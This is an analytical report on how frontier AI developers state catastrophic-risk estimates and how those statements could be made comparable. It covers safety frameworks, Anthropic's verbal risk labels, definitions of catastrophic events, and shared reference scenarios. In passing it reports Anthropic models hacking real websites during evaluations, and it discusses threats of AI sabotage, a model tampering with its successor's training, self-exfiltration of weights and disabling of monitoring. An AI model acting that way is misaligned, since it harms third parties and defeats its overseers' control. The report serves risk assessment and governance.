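# Standard units and reporting formats for comparing frontier AI risk estimates

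## What a risk estimate contains and what developers publish now

A risk estimate gives the likelihood and size of a defined harm over a stated period. Engineers have written such estimates for reactors and chemical plants for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have started to write them too. They concentrate on a few kinds of disaster, such as someone using a model to build a biological weapon, or a model with wide access inside an organization working against the people who run it.

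After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are company policies on how to identify, assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how legislators have since built on these documents. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must supply a framework to the EU AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. But developers still choose how to state the risk, so one company's statements are rarely comparable with another's.

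### Three questions

Risk analysts commonly start from a paper that Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick published in 1981. They took risk to be the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. In their notation the answer is a set of triplets,

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it does. The analyst fills in a row for every scenario worth listing, and the risk is the whole table. For a chlorine tank, one row might read "valve leaks, 1 in 50 a year, two people in hospital" and another "tank ruptures, 1 in 100,000 a year, 300 deaths" (both made up for the purpose).

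Kaplan and Garrick argued against defining risk as the sum of each probability multiplied by its damage. That sum is an average, which can be the same for a rare disaster and for frequent small accidents.

Standards bodies use shorter definitions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two of them. ISO 31000, a general standard for organizations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition because protecting human life is the main aim in the cases that worry people about frontier AI. Probability and severity match the second and third of the 1981 questions, but the scenario becomes less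 prominent. That is a loss for AI, because two developers can mean quite different things by "biological attack" without noticing.

### Why a capability threshold is not a risk estimate

Much of the numerical information developers publish describes what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will act, usually by strengthening its safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of them covers models that could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take even this fairly concrete wording to mean a doubling in researchers' productivity, so in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that it meant a doubling in the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities.

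Estimating how likely a catastrophe is in the year after a model crosses that threshold, or how many people it would hurt, requires assumptions about who has the model, what they want and which safeguards hold. Anthropic seems to see it the same way. In a passage from its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company describes the doubling as a potential early warning, not as evidence that the threat has already arrived.

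The same part of the August report gives a precise figure for a model's ability but none for the likelihood of harm. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can diagnose the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, scored 62.8%. By Mowshowitz's account, the company thinks a score of about 85% would mark a model that could fully stand in for its research staff. Anthropic described the harm from such a model as "at least plausible" and wrote that the probabilities "are difficult to assess, and we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood."

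The gap is understandable, because developers can test a model's abilities repeatedly but cannot stage a catastrophe to measure its risk. Still, readers cannot use capability figures in place of risk estimates, even to rank models roughly. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic examined how much Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 could help with known chemical and biological weapons. Sonnet 4 knew noticeably less biology and chemistry, but it was worth assessing separately because its lighter protections made it easier for a malicious user to exploit.

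### Twelve frameworks, and no clear limit in any of them

A risk estimate is most useful when a company has also declared how much risk it will accept. Risk managers call that limit a risk tolerance and express it, like the estimate, as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI looked for a risk tolerance in all twelve frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

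All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Those that set limits often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with no explicit tolerance still has one, which it reveals through the safeguards it chooses to pay for, but that outsiders can't examine it or see it loosen.

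Stelling and colleagues calculated how far companies could improve by copying one another. A company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would score 75% on governance, which covers questions such as who decides and who audits. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas in the study. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while analyzing frontier AI risk may require methods that nobody has finished developing.

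SaferAI scored what the documents promise, which may differ from what the companies do. It also scored whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A developer with excellent but unpublished estimates could score close to zero, though those estimates would be little help to an outsider comparing two companies.

### Anthropic's labels

Anthropic has since gone beyond its framework. In February 2026 it published the first Risk Report under version 3 of its scaling policy, a version that the company's policy page describes as involving reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models." The ratings in the summary of Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* look like this:

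| Threat | Overall rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models with high-stakes access | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

These are risk labels, meaning verbal ratings with no number attached. Other fields that use verbal ratings often tie each phrase to a range of probabilities. Without such ranges, the labels can be ambiguous. For example, "very low" presumably means a lower risk than "very low but not negligible," so Anthropic seems to have rated the risk from automated research as negligible. It may have meant that, or different people may have written the cells.

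A larger difficulty is that the word "low" has to cover both the chance of an event and the damage it would do. Anthropic describes the novel-weapons threat as one with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so if "low" refers only to chance, the expected harm could still be enormous. If it refers to chance and damage together, the chance must be tiny. The event is also loosely defined, since Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

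Anthropic came close to giving a figure in the sabotage section. It gave priority to versions of the threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a relative 50% or more, and noted in a footnote that a 50% rise would make the expected harm from sabotage about half the expected harm from those catastrophes. This is correct, because if a catastrophe has probability p and does harm H, a relative rise of 50% in p adds 0.5 × p × H to the expected harm. But the footnote doesn't give p. If p is 1 in 1,000, the rise adds 1 in 2,000 to the probability, and if p is 1 in 10, it adds 1 in 20, a hundred times as much.

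Anthropic concluded from its risk ratings that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test." It is hard to see how an outsider could rerun that test when the risk is stated as "very low."

### From "very low" to "low"

Six months later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts in ways its makers would clearly object to, to "low" in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. That summer Anthropic had discovered that its models had hacked real websites on three occasions during evaluations that mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Mowshowitz, the company discovered this only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

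That sounds like a straightforward update on bad news. The sequence of labels before it makes the step harder to read.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model rated the risk as very low but higher than for previous models, so the label did not change even though the risk had risen. In June, the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the alignment risk as "low" in its executive summary and "very low" in section 2.4. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. The error was trivial, but someone would probably have caught it sooner if the two passages had given 0.1% and 2%.

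In August, Anthropic changed its risk label to "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown, although Mowshowitz quotes the company as holding that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low." He also notes that elsewhere in the report Anthropic reclassified a February rating from "very low" to "low."

The rating's coverage had also changed. In February the category was sabotage, the main subject was Opus 4.6, and the threat included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations. By August the category was "misalignment in high-stakes settings," the main subjects were Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, and by Mowshowitz's reading honest mistakes no longer counted. The two ratings aren't directly comparable because the later one covers a narrower threat from stronger models. Nobody outside the company can work out how much of the rise from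 "very low" to "low" came from the incidents, the models or the new definition.

What makes this a little frustrating is that the August argument has a quantitative skeleton. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that its safeguards fail to stop. It then splits most of that total by type of misalignment, and treats each part as a product:

risk = sum over types of (probability that the type occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (fraction of that harm that gets past the safeguards)

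This is close to a proper risk calculation, but the company uses words instead of numbers. It calls hidden, severe misalignment that shows up across a wide range of situations "very unlikely" and says harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated." "Very unlikely" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. If the second phrase means that 40% of the harm gets through, the product is 1 in 250 in the first case and 1 in 25,000 in the second.

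Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add up. Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which it treats as a separate part of the total, as "low." A sum can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total could not have been "very low." He leans toward "medium," but concedes that no strict definition separates the labels and that any conclusion will be "kind of vibey." Readers therefore can't tell whether he and Anthropic disagree by a factor of three or three hundred.

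A wide range, say from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, would have shown the lack of consensus among Anthropic's staff better than an adjective does. The people who chose "low" over "very low" were already comparing magnitudes. In Anthropic's defense, a single number can mislead too. Staff who disagree on a likelihood would have to invent a consensus to publish one, and readers might quote it with more confidence than its authors had.

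### What outside reviewers could check

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

Most of METR's objections concern a survey of the model's performance inside Anthropic. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before fully automating it.

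METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone. By the time of its review, it had other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for changes that Anthropic planned to make and still finds the support inadequate.

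The reviewers could test whether the evidence was good, but not whether the risk was "very low" rather than "low," because no threshold separated the two labels. Two parties can agree on a label while assuming probabilities that differ tenfold.

A second review, covering the August section on misalignment, came out on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and base it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR states that it changed none of its conclusions during that process. In a later post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says that METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low, which is much the same position as before.

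### Developers A and B

Publishing numerical risk estimates doesn't make them comparable. Suppose Developer A reports that, with its model on the market, the chance of a biological attack killing over 100 people is 0.2% over two years, and Developer B reports that its model adds 0.8 expected deaths a year. Readers can't tell from these figures which model is more dangerous, because A gives the total probability of one kind of event over two years, while B gives the increase in expected deaths per year.

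A has given an exceedance probability, the chance of at least one event above a severity threshold within a stated period. B has given expected fatalities, an average in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. To get from A's figure to B's kind of figure, a reader needs the average death toll of the attacks that A has in mind, and "over 100" is only a floor. Suppose the average is 200 deaths. Then A's figure comes to 0.002 × 200 ÷ 2, or 0.2 deaths a year, which is well under B's 0.8. With an average of 10,000 deaths it comes to 10 a year, and A now looks far worse. (Both sums ignore the remote chance of two such attacks in the same two years.)

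B's figure of 0.8 extra deaths a year could mean an 8% chance each year of an incident that kills ten people, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 8,000. A government would prepare for those two cases very differently.

The death toll is only one missing detail. Before comparing the two statements, a reader would need to know all of the following.

| What the reader needs | Developer A | Developer B |
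|---|---|---|
| Which events count | Biological attacks | Not stated; possibly every kind of misuse or accident |
| How severe they are | Over 100 deaths, with no upper figure | Hidden inside the average |
| Which period | Two years, with no start date | "A year," with no indication of which year or for how long the rate holds |
| Compared with what | Nothing: the figure covers all such attacks in a world that has the model | A world without B's model, which B does not describe |
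| Which model, and who can use it | One model, "on the market," with unknown safeguards | One model, with no word on its release |
| How sure the developer is | A single figure | A single figure |
| What the figure rests on | Not stated | Not stated |

The difference in the fourth row can make the comparison misleading even if everything else matches. A's 0.2% includes the risk from biological attacks that people could carry out without A's model, so withdrawing the product might remove nearly all of that risk or almost none of it. B's 0.8 deaths are meant to include only those that withdrawing its product would prevent.

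## Defining the catastrophic event

Two developers can report different probabilities for the same model simply because they define the catastrophic event differently. Suppose Developer A estimates a 0.2% probability of a biological attack that kills over 100 people. For the same model, its estimate would be higher with a threshold of 50 deaths and lower with a threshold of 10,000. The size of the change depends on how quickly attacks become rarer as they become deadlier. If, for illustration, attacks became ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, a threshold of 50 deaths would give a probability 100 times as high as a threshold of 5,000.

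### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however many people it kills. The law sets no numerical probability threshold and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material."

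An earlier draft of the bill set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* and a committee of the California State Assembly.

New York also changed its threshold. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as legislators first passed it, set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured. The amended version that replaced it, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition almost word for word, with a separate clause that excludes losses in share value. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, also treats the two definitions as the same. The old text is still online, so anyone quoting the RAISE Act should check which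 version they have.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. In its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) explained that the governance framework shows how its practices align with legal requirements, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The company could truthfully give two very different probabilities for the same model, depending on which threshold it used. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the higher threshold may change.

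Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops these thresholds and uses the term in its plain meaning, giving the examples of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems." An attack that killed 2,000 people would have met the 2023 definition, but it's unclear whether it would count under the 2026 policy.

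Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no figure for severe harm. Its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks apply when a model would bring "additional expected harm at severe scale," and a lower tier for some risks covers harm that is "significant but not severe." The glossary explains both tiers but doesn't give the boundary between them. The phrase about expected harm can also be read in two ways. If "severe" meant 1,000 deaths, Google might mean that the model must add an average of 1,000 deaths, or only that it must make an event of that size more likely. A model that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an event would add 0.1 expected deaths, which is 10,000 times too few to meet the first threshold but could still meet the second.

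The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers have no standard quantitative definition of a catastrophic event. The report describes large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, a tenth of OpenAI's figure. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

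Some forecasting surveys use a much higher threshold for a catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined it as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population.

| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
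| RAISE Act as first passed | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google, "severe scale" | No figure | No figure |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic," 2026 | No figure | No figure |
| Forecasting tournament, "catastrophe" | A tenth of humanity | None |

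Thresholds for a catastrophic event range from 50 deaths to 800 million, a difference of seven orders of magnitude, and neither end is obviously right. OpenAI said it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A low threshold is closer to events that have already happened, so analysts have some history to check an estimate against.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that the numbers in Anthropic's 2023 policy lacked a rigorous justification, and warned that a company could argue for a higher death-toll threshold to put its own model in a lower risk class. The simplest remedy is to report the probability at several thresholds, including the 50 deaths used in law. A company that has modeled how an attack would unfold probably has most of what it needs to do that.

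### Which harm counts

Two companies that both use a threshold of 50 people can be counting different harms. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing about a dozen people and injuring thousands. A threshold of 50 deaths excludes that attack. SB 53 might include it, depending on how many of the injuries were "serious", a term missing from the law's list of definitions. OpenAI's governance framework mentions only fatalities beside the number 50, so readers could take it to be narrower than the law it responds to. Deaths are easier to count consistently, but a company that counts only deaths will understate the harm from chemical attacks in particular, and should estimate serious injuries separately.

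Whether an event counts as catastrophic can also depend on how long afterward deaths are counted. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and an international study in 2005 projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation among the people most exposed. The accident falls below SB 53's threshold for deaths with a one-year window and far above it with a lifetime window. SB 53 doesn't specify a window. A short window lets people settle whether an event met the definition, while a long one catches slow epidemics but relies more on statistical models.

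Indirect deaths can matter as much as direct ones. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, against the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported. Excess deaths are those above the number expected in a normal year, so they include people who died because hospitals were full. For a biological attack, a developer could reasonably count only deaths from the disease. Counting only direct deaths would be less suitable for an attack on a power grid, where most victims would die of cold or because medical equipment failed.

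### One incident or a year's total

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the harm from a single incident. Twenty attacks in a year that each killed ten people would cause 200 deaths, and none would reach the threshold. The earlier California draft covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct," which might have covered all twenty if the same people were behind them. New York's first version had no single-incident limit.

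Harm can be counted as a yearly total or by single incident, and both methods are legitimate. A yearly total includes frequent small harms, which can add up to more than a rare disaster. A single-incident rule picks out the shocks that overwhelm hospitals and governments. Comparing a figure from one method with a figure from the other can mislead, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) had to allow for this mismatch in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* when they used SB 53 as a benchmark for annual cybercrime losses.

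The hypothetical developers' estimates have the same problem. B's 0.8 is a yearly total, and if it came entirely from incidents that kill ten people each, none of it would be relevant to A's event, even if B considered only biological attacks.

A single-incident rule also needs a way to tell where one incident ends. One group might release a pathogen in three cities in the same week, and one piece of malicious software might hit a thousand companies. Counting attacks with the same perpetrator and plan as one incident handles both cases fairly well.

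### When a model has contributed enough

Suppose ten attacks occur in a world where a given model exists. The attackers get real help from the model in six of them, and two of those six would have failed without it. An estimate could attribute ten, six or two attacks to the model, depending on its counting rule.

Under SB 53's "materially contribute" standard, the figure would probably be six. The law doesn't define the phrase, but it excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Help from a model therefore still counts if a rival's chatbot would also have given it, but not if the attacker could have found it in a textbook.

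New York's first version set a stricter test when a human carried out the attack. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or safeguards had to be able to prevent or reduce the harm. Legislators dropped that test when they adopted California's wording.

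Anthropic's 2023 definition required the model to have directly caused the devastation, which "wouldn't have occurred without it." This has the advantage of measuring what withdrawing the model would change. But Kasirzadeh pointed out that it leaves out indirect causes, such as a model that helps set off an arms race between states, and that attackers might combine several models that are each harmless alone.

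A definition that counts only attacks that would not have happened without the model can miss attacks when models are interchangeable. Suppose an attacker consults two equally capable models from different companies, and either would have been enough. Removing just one model would not have prevented the attack, so neither company counts it. Under "materially contribute", both companies may count it, and adding their figures together would then count one attack twice.

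Nobody can observe what a real attacker would have done without the model. Comparing the estimated probability of attack with and without the model is easier, because it doesn't require deciding who caused any particular attack. This is a good reason to leave attribution out of the event's definition. A developer can count every attack of the chosen kind and estimate the model's share separately. If the law requires it, the developer can add a third figure for attacks to which the model materially contributed.

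### Loss of control and gradual harm

All these rules are written for an event with a date and a death toll. Loss of control, in which a model escapes the limits its developer or user has set, may have neither. Anthropic's policy describes high-stakes sabotage by AI systems as leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe." A model that tampered with its successor's training might fit that description, even though nobody would die that day. An estimate of this risk is therefore the probability of an increase in another probability. Anthropic also notes that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, so past incidents are a poor guide to how often it happens.

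SB 53 partly avoids this problem with a second, lower threshold. The law treats a model that evades control as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But developers must report to the state any loss of control that causes even one death or injury, and they must report some kinds of deception by a model even if nobody is hurt. Thresholds based on deaths would also exclude the website hacks that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk label in August.

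Gradual harms are even harder to define as an event because they have no clear start and no single responsible model, and people would disagree about which deaths to include. Kasirzadeh gives the examples of automation spreading through many fields at once and misinformation slowly wearing down trust in democratic institutions.

Anterola and colleagues had a similar difficulty with automated AI research, which could worsen many dangers without leading to any one in particular. They gave up on measuring its harm and instead proposed a threshold based on how far AI progress departs from its earlier trend. One of Google's thresholds for AI research also concerns progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates."

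For loss of control, a developer can similarly estimate the probability of a precursor that people can observe and date. It might estimate how likely a model is, within a year, to copy its own weights to a computer outside the company, or to disable monitoring for more than a day before anyone notices. The probability that such an event leads to mass deaths would need a separate estimate, with much wider uncertainty. For gradual harms, the developer could estimate the probability that a chosen indicator reaches a given level by a given date.

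A weakness of precursors is that companies may choose ones that rarely occur or have little to do with the eventual harm. If a developer can't estimate a harm, it should say so, because readers tend to take a missing number for zero.

### A definition for Developer A

The invented Developer A could define its event like this:

A biological attack is a deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin, or several releases by the same people under one plan. It counts as a catastrophic event if more than 100 people worldwide die of the resulting disease or poisoning within one year of the first release, whether or not the attackers used an AI model.

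"Release" here means the release of the pathogen or toxin, not the launch of A's product. The attack must begin within the two years A's estimate covers, and A counts only deaths within the one-year window that follows. An attack late in the second year could therefore qualify because of deaths in the third. The definition excludes injuries, economic losses and people who die because hospitals are full. This makes the count simpler, but a government planning for an epidemic might want a somewhat broader definition.

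If A's 0.2% refers to this event, other people can estimate the same thing and disagree with A about the number. A's estimate would also imply at least a 0.2% probability of a biological attack that kills over 50 people, because every attack that kills over 100 also kills over 50. SB 53's definition requires the model to have materially contributed, whereas A counts every attack, so 0.2% is not a lower bound under that definition.

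Arithmetic alone can't convert B's 0.8 deaths a year into A's terms. The conversion requires going back to the calculation behind B's average, picking out the attacks that fit the definition, and estimating how likely they are.

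## Choosing shared reference scenarios

A reference scenario is a fully specified harmful event whose probability every developer estimates. Without one, two developers could adopt the same definition of a biological attack and still have different attacks in mind. One might picture a lone amateur and the other a well-funded terrorist group, and their probabilities would then differ even if they agreed completely about what a model can do.

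### What the scenario fixes

A shared scenario has to specify the attacker, the target, the means of attack, the safeguards and the severity threshold. For safeguards outside the model, such as a hospital's security software, every developer should make the same assumptions. The scenario shouldn't standardize developers' own safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, because readers want to compare them. It can instead call for two estimates from each developer, one with its safeguards as released and one with them removed.

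The developer then supplies the probability of the scenario over a stated period, a range around it, the probability without its model, and the evidence behind all three.

For the invented pair, a reference scenario might read:

A small group with no state support carries out a biological attack on the public in one large city. More than 100 people die within a year.

A published biological scenario should give only the actor, the target and the size of the harm, because a realistic account of the means could help an attacker. Developers still need to assume the same means, so a government body could describe them in a confidential annex for the specialists who make the estimates.

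A's and B's published figures only set upper limits on their answers. A's 0.2% over two years covers every attack that fits its definition, so its answer can't be higher than that. B's model adds 0.8 expected deaths a year from all causes. Since each attack in the scenario kills more than 100 people, B's model can add at most 0.8 ÷ 100, or 0.8 percentage points, to the yearly probability. This assumes that the model doesn't also save lives, which would offset some of the deaths in B's total. To give more precise answers, both companies would have to make new estimates.

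A reference scenario can be too specific. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) reproduces a scenario that the US government's terrorism insurance program sent to insurers, in which a car bomb scatters radioactive material from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing to the northeast. The detail helps insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, because they can look up which of their customers are inside the zone. But the same detail would make a probability estimate useless, because the chance of that bomb going off on that corner at that hour is practically zero. Scenarios for estimating likelihood should describe a broad class of events, such as a radioactive bomb in the center of any large American city.

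### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored the twelve safety frameworks, published a method for turning a scenario into a numerical risk estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work as follows.

1. Choose the scenarios by combining types of actor, target and attack. Their cyber examples gave 560 combinations, which they cut down by looking at past incidents, plausibility and the ways AI might help.
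2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. Their product is the expected annual damage.
3. Estimate the four factors for a baseline world where attackers get no real benefit from AI, using incident records and case studies.
4. Pick measurable indicators of a model's ability, such as benchmark scores.
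5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the whole scenario.

The chance of success needs the most work, because an attack has many stages and the attacker has to get through all of them, so small changes at each stage compound. In a hypothetical attack with five stages and an 80% chance of success at each, the attacker succeeds 33% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 90%, the overall success rate rises to 59%.

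In the fifth step, the experts estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to succeed in writing this kind of malware if a certain benchmark task is the hardest that the model solves more than nine times in ten. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty per factor, discuss the results as a group and then revise their answers. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work.

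In the last step, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times, switching between experts. Drawing from one expert at a time keeps each person's views together, so a pessimist's high success rates aren't mixed with an optimist's low damage estimates. The output can support a claim such as "an X% chance of more than $Y in annual cyber damage."

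Murray and colleagues tested their review process by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and spotting a wrong probability is easier than estimating one accurately.

### Nine cyberattacks

The same team, with a larger group of outside experts, applied the method to cybercrime and cyberwarfare in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They chose nine scenarios and graded attackers from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the most capable states).

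| Attacker | Target | Means |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Wealthy or data-rich organizations | Deceptive messages and business email fraud |
| OC2 | Wealthy or data-rich organizations | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Wealthy or data-rich organizations | Phishing and password-stealing software |
| OC3 | Wealthy or data-rich organizations | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware |
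| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Government, defense and communications | Espionage |

The ransomware and sabotage scenarios come in pairs so that the team could see whether AI lets attackers take on bigger, better-defended targets.

Nine human experts estimated one of the nine scenarios in two rounds. To widen coverage, the team prompted language models to play security experts with different backgrounds, and had one human expert check their answers for implausible values. The indicators were Cybench (40 tasks from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

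In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than in the baseline world. It rose significantly further for a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks. Of the 14 attack stages the team considered, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code, and doing the final damage. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more than the other.

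Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so finding an increase in seven of the nine doesn't mean that AI makes seven-ninths of cyberattacks worse. The selection also makes it more surprising that the other two showed no increase.

The simulated experts gave similar probabilities to the human experts, but often expected a smaller increase in quantities such as the number of attackers. Their total risk estimates were lower, and the gap widened for more capable models. If the same is true of scenarios that no human panel estimated, the simulated estimates there are probably lower than human experts would give. The human experts also disagreed widely with each other about quantities. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, and hopes that publishing them will let experts find where they disagree.

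If two developers separately estimated the number of attackers and how often an attack succeeds in the same scenario, a reader might find that they agree on the number of attackers and differ only on the success rate.

The cyber risk models would need some changes before developers could use them to compare products. They assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying an open model, so two companies with equally capable systems and very different safeguards would get the same result. The risk models also count only economic damage in dollars. Their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not how much attacks vary, so Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate risk where a few enormous events do most of the harm. They recommend modeling those events separately, and most of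 the cases that matter for catastrophic risk would be in that group.

### Insurers, banks and reactors

Shared scenarios are routine in other fields. Lloyd's of London is an insurance market made up of syndicates, each of which takes on risks separately. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describes the mandatory disasters that Lloyd's uses to test both the syndicates and the market as a whole. Every syndicate reports its estimated losses from each one. Past sets have included hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in California.

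In its 2026 guidance, Lloyd's told syndicates with their own risk models that their estimated loss on a scenario must not exceed 80% of their required capital plus forecast profit, or 30% after reinsurance. Syndicates also submit two scenarios of their own, "Alternative A" and "Alternative B," and for 2027 Lloyd's added a form to make their descriptions consistent. AI developers could similarly submit the two worst scenarios they can think of that aren't on the common list.

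Bank supervisors write the scenarios for stress tests. The US Federal Reserve publishes a new hypothetical recession each year. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. Large banks submit detailed data about their loans and investments, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to calculate how much capital each would have left. The European Banking Authority runs its test every two years. Banks do most of the calculations themselves using a prescribed method, and supervisors check the results. The American approach is better for comparison because it applies the same models to every bank, but it requires a supervisor with the data and skill to do the modeling.

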